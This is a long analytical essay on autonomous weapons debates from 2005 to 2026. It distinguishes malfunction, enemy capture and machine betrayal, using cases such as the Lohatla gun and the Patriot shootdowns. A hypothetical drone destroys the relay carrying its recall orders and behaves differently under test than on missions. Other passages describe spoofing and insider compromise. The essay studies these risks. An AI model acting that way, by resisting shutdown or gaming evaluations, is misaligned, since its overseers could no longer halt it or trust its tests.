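# Malfunction, capture and rebellion in the debate over autonomous weapons, 2005 to 2026

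## Three ways an autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and since about 2005 officers, engineers, lawyers and diplomats have argued over how far to expand their use. Much of that argument concerns attacks that the weapon's owners never intended, which the US Defense Department calls unintended engagements. These can happen because the weapon malfunctions, an enemy takes control of it, or it pursues an aim of its own against the people who run it. The three dangers require different precautions, but writers on autonomous weapons have often treated them as one.

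The definition of an autonomous weapon used here follows US policy. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced one from 2012, applies the term to any system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Whether a system qualifies depends on what the operator still has to do, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. "Select" has a narrow meaning here. An officer who sends a missile against a particular column of tanks has selected the target, while an officer who sends a weapon to look for any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon. The directive explicitly excludes cyber weapons and mines, although a landmine should qualify by this test.

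Other governments have not agreed to this wording or to any other. After the first UN talks on the subject, in May 2014, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre described serious discussion and a strong sense of confusion about its subject. Twelve years later Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means. The newest dispute is over software. In *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the term should also cover programs that pick targets and direct other weapons, because the decision to strike is moving from the drone to these programs.

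### What the person still does

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) helped popularise a three-level classification of weapons by the role left to a human. Each level has a working example.

In semi-autonomous operation, a weapon needs human approval before each attack. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds, tracks the incoming round, calculates the shot and marks the sky around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone. It fires only after a soldier has checked the target and pressed a button.

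In supervised operation, the machine attacks without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. Warships carry the Phalanx gun to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each burst. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament, the version on Royal Navy ships can reportedly track six targets at once and, in automatic mode, engage missiles without immediate human supervision. The crew can then only switch it off. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* describes the supervisor as someone who can stop further firing.

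In fully autonomous operation, no one can step in. The Harpy, a small Israeli aircraft with a built-in warhead, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, looks for radars and dives into one. Its operators know roughly where enemy radars may be but not which one it will hit, and they may be unable to call it back. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars but flies for only about four and a half minutes, so the crew has to aim it at a known or likely target. US policy treats missiles like the HARM as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target before launch, although nobody approves anything afterwards.

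Many writers describe these levels as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The phrase is handy but has misled people. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing an American rule that a human must be in the loop, when no such rule exists. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, proposes dropping the image because it suited simple, step-by-step systems but fits complex ones badly.

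"Fully autonomous" causes trouble of its own, because some people use it for a lack of supervision and others for sophistication. The Harpy is fully autonomous in the sense of supervision and rather simple as a machine. CSIS has sophistication in mind when it states that no one has fielded a drone able to plan its route, find its target and choose how to strike, all without a link to an operator. Russia's V2U comes closest, in its view. (The same paper later has Russia "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which shows how slippery the phrase is.)

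### The same burnt trucks, told three times

Suppose an army sends an armed drone over a front line with orders to destroy supply trucks inside a box on the map, unless they carry a radio beacon that marks them as friendly. A crew forty kilometres back can call off the attack. The drone destroys three of its own army's trucks. One of them held the relay antenna that linked the crew to the drone, so the order to stop never arrived.

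In the malfunction version, the drone's vision software learned to recognise trucks from summer photographs. Snow confuses the drone's landmark matching, so it places the box two valleys too far west, over its own side. A software update the week before also disabled the beacons. Nobody intended any of this, and the relay truck was there by bad luck. The army fixes the problem by adding winter pictures and repairing the update. Until then, it grounds every drone of the same type, because they all have the same flaw.

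An enemy could also cause the same attack. Months earlier, the other side recovered a crashed drone and took it apart to learn how it fixes its position. On this morning, its engineers broadcast false satellite signals that shift the box westwards. This is called spoofing, which means feeding a system false signals or data so that it misreads its situation. They also jam the beacons, and they choose the hour because they know when the relay truck will pass. To prevent this, the army needs navigation signals that an outsider cannot forge; winter photographs would not help. Once the army has those signals, the enemy studies what changed and tries something else, perhaps using a stolen maintenance password or bribing a technician who needs money. Either would count as adversarial capture, which covers disloyal insiders as well as foreign hackers.

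In the last version, the drone has its position right and correctly classes the trucks as friendly, with no snow or enemy engineers to interfere. Its planning software was trained in a simulator, where each destroyed vehicle earned points and each recall order ended the run. The designers wanted a drone that fights well and returns when told, but the training produced software that pursues points and plans around recalls. The relay truck sends the recall orders, so the drone destroys it and its two escorts, then goes back to hunting. If the army added a second relay, the software could plan around that too. A test before the next flight may prove little if the software can tell a test from a mission and follows orders only until it passes. The army has to change what the software aims at, or keep the means of stopping it out of its reach.

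The evidence for these stories is not equally strong. Faults in air-defence systems have killed friendly pilots, and armies routinely jam and deceive each other's weapons. So far, weapons that deliberately betray their own side have appeared only in argument and fiction. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) call weapons completely beyond human control largely a conceptual possibility. Betrayal would require more than a loss of control, since a Harpy in flight may be impossible to recall without having turned against its own side.

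What AI researchers call goal misspecification, an objective that differs from what the designers want, becomes betrayal only when the machine acts against attempts to stop it. If the drone that seeks points shoots the wrong truck but then obeys the order to stop, its designers made an error and the case is a malfunction. A bug also causes a malfunction, unless an enemy exploits it to take control of the weapon, which makes the case a capture.

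### What adapts and what does not

The three causes are worth distinguishing because they respond differently to safeguards. A malfunction does not adapt to a safeguard, an enemy trying to take control of the weapon adapts from outside the machine, and a machine with its own goal would adapt from inside.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Say the army installs two checks, and each misses one wrong target in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both checks fail together once in ten thousand cases:

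0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Engineers rely on this multiplication whenever they add a backup. It can go wrong even for plain faults, because one event may disable both checks. Separate faults can also coincide, as when snow knocked out the map while an update was silencing the beacons. But such faults coincide by accident, and they don't adapt when someone adds a third check. An enemy searches for a single trick that passes both checks and can then use it every time, so the figure of one in ten thousand no longer applies. Machines that pursued goals against their operators would be in an even stronger position, because they are already past the checks. They hold the passwords, send the status reports and are themselves the thing being tested.

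| Cause | Whose intention | Does it adapt to safeguards? | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction: a fault, a design error or an unforeseen situation | Nobody's | No | Testing, backups, a person who can halt the weapon |
| Adversarial capture: someone seizes, hacks, deceives or reprograms the weapon | An outsider's or a disloyal insider's | Yes, from outside the machine | Encryption, tamper-proof hardware, control over who has access |
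| Goal-directed betrayal: the machine pursues a conflicting aim and resists being stopped | The machine's own aim | Yes, from inside the machine | Correcting the objective, outside monitoring, limits the machine cannot alter |

A switch that cuts power to the missiles helps in all three cases, though an enemy may try to jam it and a goal-pursuing machine may try to keep anyone from using it. Encryption doesn't help in every case, because it can't prevent a malfunction caused by snow.

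### Who argues, and how they frame the danger

Militaries buy the weapons and write the rules for using them. The US plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has just set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Roboticists have taken both sides; Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban was premature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outthink their makers. AI researchers have spoken to diplomats directly, as Stuart Russell of Berkeley did in Geneva in 2015. Campaigners popularised the name "killer robots", and many of them object even to weapons that work exactly as intended. Human Rights Watch (2023), one of their leading groups, found that the updated American directive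 kept significant loopholes from the old one. UN delegates have met on the subject since 2014 without producing a treaty. In November 2026, 128 countries settled for talks until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. Companies that build AI have recently joined the debate, not always by choice. The Pentagon blacklisted the developer Anthropic, which had refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

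People with such different jobs tend to frame the danger differently. A framing emphasizes some features of a problem and so suggests a cause and a remedy. If people call the burning of the trucks an accident, the natural next step is an engineering inquiry, but if they call it a mutiny, they ask whether anyone should build such machines. Bächle and Bareis go further and argue that debate helps shape what the public thinks autonomous weapons are, because people use their imagination to fill the gaps left by vague definitions. That seems right about policy and budgets, which follow what people believe the weapon to be, but the debate doesn't change why a particular drone fired.

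Two framings dominate the debate: rebellion, in which a machine turns on its makers, and accident, in which engineering or operation fails. Writers who use the accident framing often count enemy interference among the causes. In his 2016 study, for example, Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on friendly forces, and lists hacking, enemy manipulation, surprises in the environment and software errors as possible causes. His chapter on the enemy is titled "Normal Accidents in Competitive Environments". The American directive also puts coding errors and cyber-attacks under the single word "failure". Scharre had led the group that drafted its first version (note to Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

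There are sensible reasons to group enemy hacking with accidents, but doing so makes it easy to forget that an enemy adapts. Scharre defines failure as a loss of control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intends, and a hacked drone fits that definition as well as a broken one. The person who can halt the weapon limits the damage in both cases, without having to know which it is. For soldiers, the enemy is also part of the normal working conditions. But as Scharre himself writes, adversaries would have strong incentives to hack such weapons and turn them on friendly forces. A failure rate measured last year is therefore a poor guide to how a weapon will fare against an opponent who has spent the year looking for a way in.

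Scharre treats betrayal differently in the same study. He opens with the popular fear of "robots run amok" and traces part of it to everyday annoyance with machines that do exactly what they were told, like an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m. He turns the fear of revolt into a point about brittleness, a program's inability to step outside its instructions. In a footnote, he writes that machines with general intelligence, which might not be brittle in this way, could bring "potentially more serious challenges," and he refers the reader to Bostrom.

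## How the early debate ran the three causes together, 2005 to 2012

Early in 2005, the US Army was about to send its first armed robots to Iraq. Gordon Johnson, who led robotics work at Joint Forces Command, told a reporter that the military's lawyers knew of no rule against robots making life-or-death decisions. People had asked him what would happen if a robot destroyed a school bus instead of the tank parked nearby. He answered that the military would not trust a robot with that decision until it was confident the robot could make it. That answer suits the question, which was about a malfunction.

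A soldier would steer and fire those robots by remote control, but the Army had larger plans. Its Future Combat Systems project aimed to replace the main battle tank with a network of vehicles, aircraft and guns, many of which would need no crew. Journalists called this a robot army, a phrase the Australian philosopher Sparrow (2007) thought not unreasonable in *Killer Robots*. When he contacted the project's manager, the manager quickly insisted that a human would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow expected that promise to erode, because battles were speeding up and an enemy could attack the radio link to the human. The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2009, but drones such as the Predator kept the debate going. Sparrow (2010) remarked that questions which had looked like science fiction ten years earlier were now urgent matters of policy.

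### "Robots running amok"

At a conference in Britain in February 2008, the roboticist Noel Sharkey warned that robots might commit war crimes, and Rear Admiral Chris Parry warned that terrorists or criminals might use them against their owners. According to reports that April, armed robots in Iraq had aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without any command. Later reports contradicted this and described only malfunctions during development and testing.

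Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) collected these episodes in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research. They wanted to guide military robotics without delaying it. But Congress had demanded that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and they feared that such deadlines would encourage careless design. They also noted that the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

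Their list of technical problems includes "Robots running amok", a scenario taken from novels and films in which robots break free from their programming. They say this might happen through learning, building other robots without the same constraints, malfunction, a programming error, or hacking. Only the first two come close to betrayal, but all five would look much alike to a soldier under fire from his own side's robot.

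Lin and colleagues did not think malfunction, capture and rebellion were equally likely. They expected that robots able to manufacture other robots, or to develop enough intelligence to escape their programmed morality, would not appear "for quite some time". They considered hacking a near-term possibility. Accidents had already happened, including a cannon malfunction that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, and they thought it would be naive to expect no more.

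| Route | Heading in the 2008 study | How near | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction or programming error | "Robots running amok", and again under "First-generation problem" | Already happening | Staged testing before use |
| Hacking or reprogramming by an enemy | "Robots running amok" | Near | Self-defence, to keep the robot out of enemy hands |
| A rogue officer who takes control | "Unauthorized overrides" | A persistent worry with any devastating weapon | Ethical officers, procedures and technical safeguards |
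| Learning or self-replication that escapes the programming | "Robots running amok" | Remote | More study, without a pause in research |

The paper's grouping is odd in two ways. It puts an enemy who reprograms a robot under the same heading as a robot that outgrows its makers, but gives a separate heading to the rogue officer, who may do exactly what the enemy does. It also names the category after rebellion but explains it as a stronger version of an old fear about capture. Earlier weapons needed an operator, whom an opponent could attack, but an autonomous robot has no such weak point. The paper then discusses precautions against capture and reprogramming rather than revolt, and says a kill switch might help or might give the enemy something to exploit.

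The categories also shift within the study. The introduction treats malfunction and "robots gone wild" as one worry, and capture and hacking as another. In the conclusions, robots run amok through malfunction, programming error, or capture and hacking, and learning is no longer listed as a cause. The study evidently had no settled definition of "amok", though it was fairly consistent about what was near and what was far off.

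This mattered for the safeguards they proposed. They mainly recommended long, realistic testing, first in places without people, then through a series of harder trials, with civilians nearby only at the end. They would let an army deploy the robots once the robots' mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. They expected such testing to relieve most of the main concerns about risk, though they conceded elsewhere that nobody can certify millions of lines of code as free of errors. Testing is a sound safeguard against malfunction but a much weaker one against an enemy who adapts.

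Lin and colleagues considered applying the precautionary principle to machines that escape their programming. Under that principle, research should slow or stop until people understand a possible catastrophe. They wrote that someone who feared a "Terminator" future might want a ban, but that the problem was too distant to justify even a delay. That was a reasonable judgement about the robots of 2008, but it left the fear that gave the category its name without a safeguard of its own.

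### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomous" made this kind of mixing easy. Engineers use it to describe a machine that operates without outside control, while philosophers are more likely to mean an agent that chooses its own ends, as Immanuel Kant did when he made autonomy the basis of morality.

Lin and colleagues deliberately chose the engineer's meaning of autonomy, setting aside free will and moral responsibility. They defined a machine as autonomous if, once activated, it can operate in the real world without external control for extended periods. They also considered a purely technical measure, how long a system can run before it checks back with a human. By that measure a landmine has infinite autonomy. They thought the measure useless for ethics because a landmine makes no choices, and the risks that interested them came from machines that make unexpected or undesirable ones.

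Once the definition of autonomy included choices again, the paper soon began to use the word in its philosophical sense. A footnote places autonomy on a spectrum that runs from bacteria, through children and some present-day robots, to "fully-autonomous, moral agents". Elsewhere the paper describes the Phalanx gun as apparently fully autonomous. When it discusses whether robots might one day deserve rights, it imagines "Kantian autonomous agents, making their own goals for themselves". On a single scale, each step away from human control looks like a step towards a machine with its own purposes.

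But a Harpy that nobody can recall has a great deal of the engineer's autonomy and practically none of the philosopher's. Sparrow's paper gives an example of the reverse. Modern fighter pilots rely on software that interprets radar signals and marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot still decides whether to shoot, so an engineer would call the arrangement semi-autonomous. Sparrow asks what would follow if the software's information were wrong, perhaps even "deliberately" misleading. A machine with an aim of its own could bring about an attack this way without firing a weapon, and a rule that a human must approve each shot would not prevent it.

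Learning does not fit neatly under either meaning. Lin and colleagues point out that if designers could predict what a robot would learn, they would program it that way from the start. Some surprise is therefore to be expected. Usually it will be a plain error, such as a robot that has learned to recognise the wrong vehicles, but people who saw only the behaviour might struggle to tell such an error from rebellion.

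### Who answers for a robot's war crime?

Sparrow deliberately used the philosopher's meaning of "autonomous". He wrote that weapons that merely act without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other modern long-range weapons. He was concerned with machines that act on something like their own beliefs, desires and values, and revise them with experience. He took no position on whether anyone would build such a machine, but asked what would follow if someone did.

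In Sparrow's example, a robot aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the attack involves no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The aircraft understands the situation and has a reason for attacking, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or because it wants revenge for robot comrades lost in battle. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial here.

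His argument starts from the premise that nobody may justly fight a war by means that typically leave no one justly responsible for the deaths. He reasons that an army owes its enemies at least that much respect, and that there must be people to whom the rules of war apply. He then considers who could be held responsible.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon could choose wrong targets, the buyers accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns may do things its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those things would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

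The commanding officer also accepts a risk, like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for a choice the officer did not control.

The remaining option is to hold the machine itself responsible. Sparrow argues that docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be as grave as sending a soldier, and the main reason for building it would disappear.

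Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because nobody can fairly take the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are too young to answer for those choices.

The bombing is close to betrayal, because the aircraft acts for reasons its owners did not give it, although it never resists them because nobody tries to stop the attack. It is not a malfunction, since Sparrow has excluded every error, and no enemy has captured the aircraft. The argument fails without the aircraft's own reasons. Sparrow accepts that if autonomy meant only unpredictability, the officer would be responsible, as with a stray shell, so his conclusion does not apply to the Harpy. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, report that versions of the argument nevertheless became the central moral case against killer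 robots, and that Human Rights Watch credited it in 2012.

### Bridges, drugs and killer robots

Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's conclusion even for the machines he had in mind. They think it is clear who is responsible for the killings by child soldiers in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel force from northern Uganda: its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm and train the children. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, and so would be arming a robot that is not quite a responsible agent.

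This seems right for most cases. The two philosophers concede, though, that when children kill and their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, sometimes no one is fully responsible. A commander might offer the same excuse after a robot's atrocity, but it would be weak if the commander had knowingly armed a machine that could revise its own aims.

For simpler robots, they turn to engineering. Every bridge has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that its builders must achieve given the costs and dangers. If a seven-tonne truck brings down a bridge with a posted limit of five tonnes, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, and making it stronger would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere, nobody is at fault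 for the deaths. Drugs also have tolerance levels. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient per thousand, they have to count many patients before they know whether a drug meets that standard, so one bad reaction proves little.

A killer robot would have a tolerance level too. Regulators would set the level, engineers would build the robot to meet it, and commanders would use the robot only in the conditions the level allowed. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the level permitted, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants, there could be wrongful deaths for which nobody deserved blame.

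Civilians in the enemy country never agreed to this, so Simpson and Müller have to explain why it would be fair to them. They borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which means 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20. Another leaves only 11, but does so by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000:

19,000,000 × 1/19,000,000 + 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11

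The second policy saves more lives and still looks wrong, because a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of the others. Robots need not raise civilians' risk for the benefit of soldiers. If a civilian's risk of unjust death is lower when robots fight alongside humans than when only humans fight, civilians are safer than before, even though the soldiers who stay at home gain more. The philosophers therefore allow killer robots on two conditions: the risk to civilians must be lower with robots than without them, and it must be as low as technology can make it. People already disagreed about whether robots would meet the first condition. Arkin expected that they would, and Sharkey that they would not.

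The scheme suits malfunctions, whose rate engineers can measure and reduce, but an enemy who seized control of a thousand robots could push r₂ above r₁ in an afternoon. Simpson and Müller exclude such people in a parenthesis about anyone responsible for creating the conditions that exceed the tolerance level. They also leave out betrayal, because the malfunctions they consider blameless occur in machines whose ends the programmers have fixed, such as an automated elevator. Sparrow's vengeful aircraft is very different from an elevator, so the engineering half of their reply does not apply to it, and they have to rely on their point about negligence instead.

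### Accidental war and robot revolution

*How Just Could a Robot War Be?*, a 2008 paper by the American philosopher Peter Asaro, treats accidental war and robot revolution in one just-war analysis. Asaro imagines robots taking over a nation in a kind of revolution or civil war and asks whether another nation would have just cause to intervene, according to an H+ Magazine article quoted in Lifeboat's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*. He concludes that autonomous weapons are neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under just-war theory.

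Just-war theory can cover an attack by robots, but the response it supports would depend on the cause. If one country's robots crossed a border and opened fire because of a malfunction, their government could switch them off and apologise, and a counter-attack might start a war that nobody wanted. If a hacker in a third country had sent them, the victim would have a grievance against that country instead. If the robots had overthrown their own government, nobody would be left to call them off, and the people they had overthrown might welcome an invasion. A state under attack would have to work out which of these had happened, probably within hours.

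By the end of the decade Asaro wanted an international ban on autonomous lethal systems. He did not think critics had to prove that autonomy was a "critical disjunction", a complete break with earlier weapons. Part of his case, set out in *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (Asaro 2010), rests on malfunction. Supporters of the American "Star Wars" missile defence plan had argued that humans would react too slowly to a nuclear attack, so the defence and the retaliation should be automatic. Asaro replied that the automatic system might be the greater danger. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 10,000 each year, and the chance of the system starting a nuclear war by mistake were 1 in 1,000, the system would cause ten catastrophes for each one it prevented, even if it stopped every real attack.

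He thought the same reasoning applied to battlefield robots, with smaller stakes. A wrong decision might kill tens or hundreds of people at a time, "unless you are worried about robots taking over". In that exception, the stakes are again on the scale of nuclear war, where, as he had just argued, people's intuitions about small probabilities are least reliable.

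## Malfunction: accidents, fail-safes and built-in rules

Asaro assumed his accident rates for the sake of argument. Writers who wanted real malfunctions usually cited two cases. In October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine of the country's own soldiers, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Software was partly to blame for the Patriot shootdowns but not for the gun deaths, although both are known as cases of software killing people on its own side.

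### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen (fourteen in early reports) at an army training ground in the Northern Cape. It stood at the right-hand end of a line of eight such guns, spaced twenty metres apart. The gun jammed, as happens from time to time, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When it started again, it swung to the left and fired a burst down the line.

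The first newspaper accounts made the accident sound like a rampage. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed a report that a "computerised" gun had swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. ITWeb reported that the military was looking into a software glitch. The Register presented the accident as a revolt in its headline, *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), and asked in the line below whether a glitch was to blame for the "berserker".

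The defence minister described a much shorter sequence to parliament, fifteen to twenty shots in an eighth of a second, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He also said that all eight guns were in manual mode that day. In manual mode, the crew sights the gun on the target and clamps the barrel so that it cannot move sideways. A computer keeps the barrel within set limits only in electric mode.

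According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a board of inquiry reported in January 2008 that the connection between the selector lever for the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had already failed on a gun of this kind in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. The board and the police both cleared the software and found no human negligence, according to Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, was sure there had been negligence. His information suggested that the gun lacked its end-stops, which keep the mounting from turning outside its arc and cut its power if it starts to.

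One of the most cited "robot" accidents of the decade involved a clamped gun in manual mode with a broken part. Lin and colleagues still used it in 2008 as evidence that accidents with military robots had begun. Commentators continue to link accidents to robots or AI before anyone knows the cause. After a mistaken but non-fatal shootdown over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the event to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, although a veteran quoted in the article was puzzled about how the shootdown could have happened.

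A fifth of the guns in the fleet had the same hidden fault, which is the one lesson from this case that applies to autonomous weapons.

### Two aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot is an air-defence system with a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In its semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

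The British board of inquiry listed eight contributing factors in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though it needed to cover only those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes that would have given it a second way to query the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the soldiers were on their own. It also thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified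 the aircraft as its path changed.

American investigators gave more weight to the transponder. They concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the next accident. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and studied both shootdowns for the Army. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at once.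 The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile but instead found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts differ on who was at fault. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated launch procedures. Hawley thinks the crews did what they were trained to do. He reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, but a Central Command spokeswoman quoted in Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

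Software was partly to blame for both losses. In the Tornado case it worked as written, but a friendly aircraft could meet its criteria for a threat, which is a design error and therefore a malfunction in the sense used here. In the F/A-18 case it classified interference as a missile, and the controls let an officer order the system to fire without realising it. But the software alone would not have caused either loss. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also blamed the identification equipment, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the poor flow of information between air-defence systems. The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and that operators had learned to trust it. In Iraq, however, they faced nine missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights.

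Those numbers explain why a fairly accurate system can still be dangerous. Patriots made eleven engagements, and two of them hit friendly aircraft:

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18 per cent of engagements

2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent of flights

Both rates are calculated from the same two mistakes. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare errors make up a large share of the shots. A Patriot force that intercepted all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,500 for an enemy would have fired at about as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

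Hawley traces the trust in Patriot's automatic mode back decades. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriots work lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to identify, and the first instructions told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. The Army later reduced its crews' training and experience. By 2003 the officers who controlled Patriot fire had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes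 Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

An earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), quotes an Army board that found the culture of Patriot units taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The board thought the Patriot too lethal for people with so little training.

### Are such accidents normal?

Scharre classes the Patriot shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone has time to step in. In a system with both properties, some combination of small faults will eventually produce a serious accident. Such accidents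 are "normal" in the sense that they are inevitable in the long run, though they may still be rare.

The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water came through. A repair tag covered the light on the control panel that showed the valve was closed. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took thirteen seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

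Any of these faults would have been easy to fix beforehand, but fixing them would not have protected the plant from a different combination of faults. Perrow therefore thought that the options for some systems are to live with the risk, redesign them radically or shut them down.

Other scholars of organisations, among them Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, are more hopeful. They studied "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. People in these organisations expect failure, look for small signs of it and learn from near misses. American submarines are the best evidence. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost sixteen of them outside combat, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced strict checks on design, materials and construction, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under that programme.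 Nuclear submarines are certainly complex, so Perrow's theory can't mean that discipline makes little difference.

This discipline is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Scharre points out that the submarine service is a small, special community and that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thinks it is effectively impossible to hold every military unit in many countries to the same standard. Hawley found that Patriot units fell short of it even after 2003, partly because soldiers were routinely reassigned before they became really good at the job.

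A good reputation also does not last by itself. Hawley lists aircraft carrier flight decks among high-reliability organisations. Between December 2024 and May 2025 the carrier *Harry S. Truman* hit a cargo ship, one of its jets fell off the deck and another went over the side while landing, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The carrier's own escort, the cruiser *Gettysburg*, shot down another of the carrier's jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many problems, some of them systemic, contributed to the shootdown, and that the crew was under extra stress because an enemy attack had come sooner than expected.

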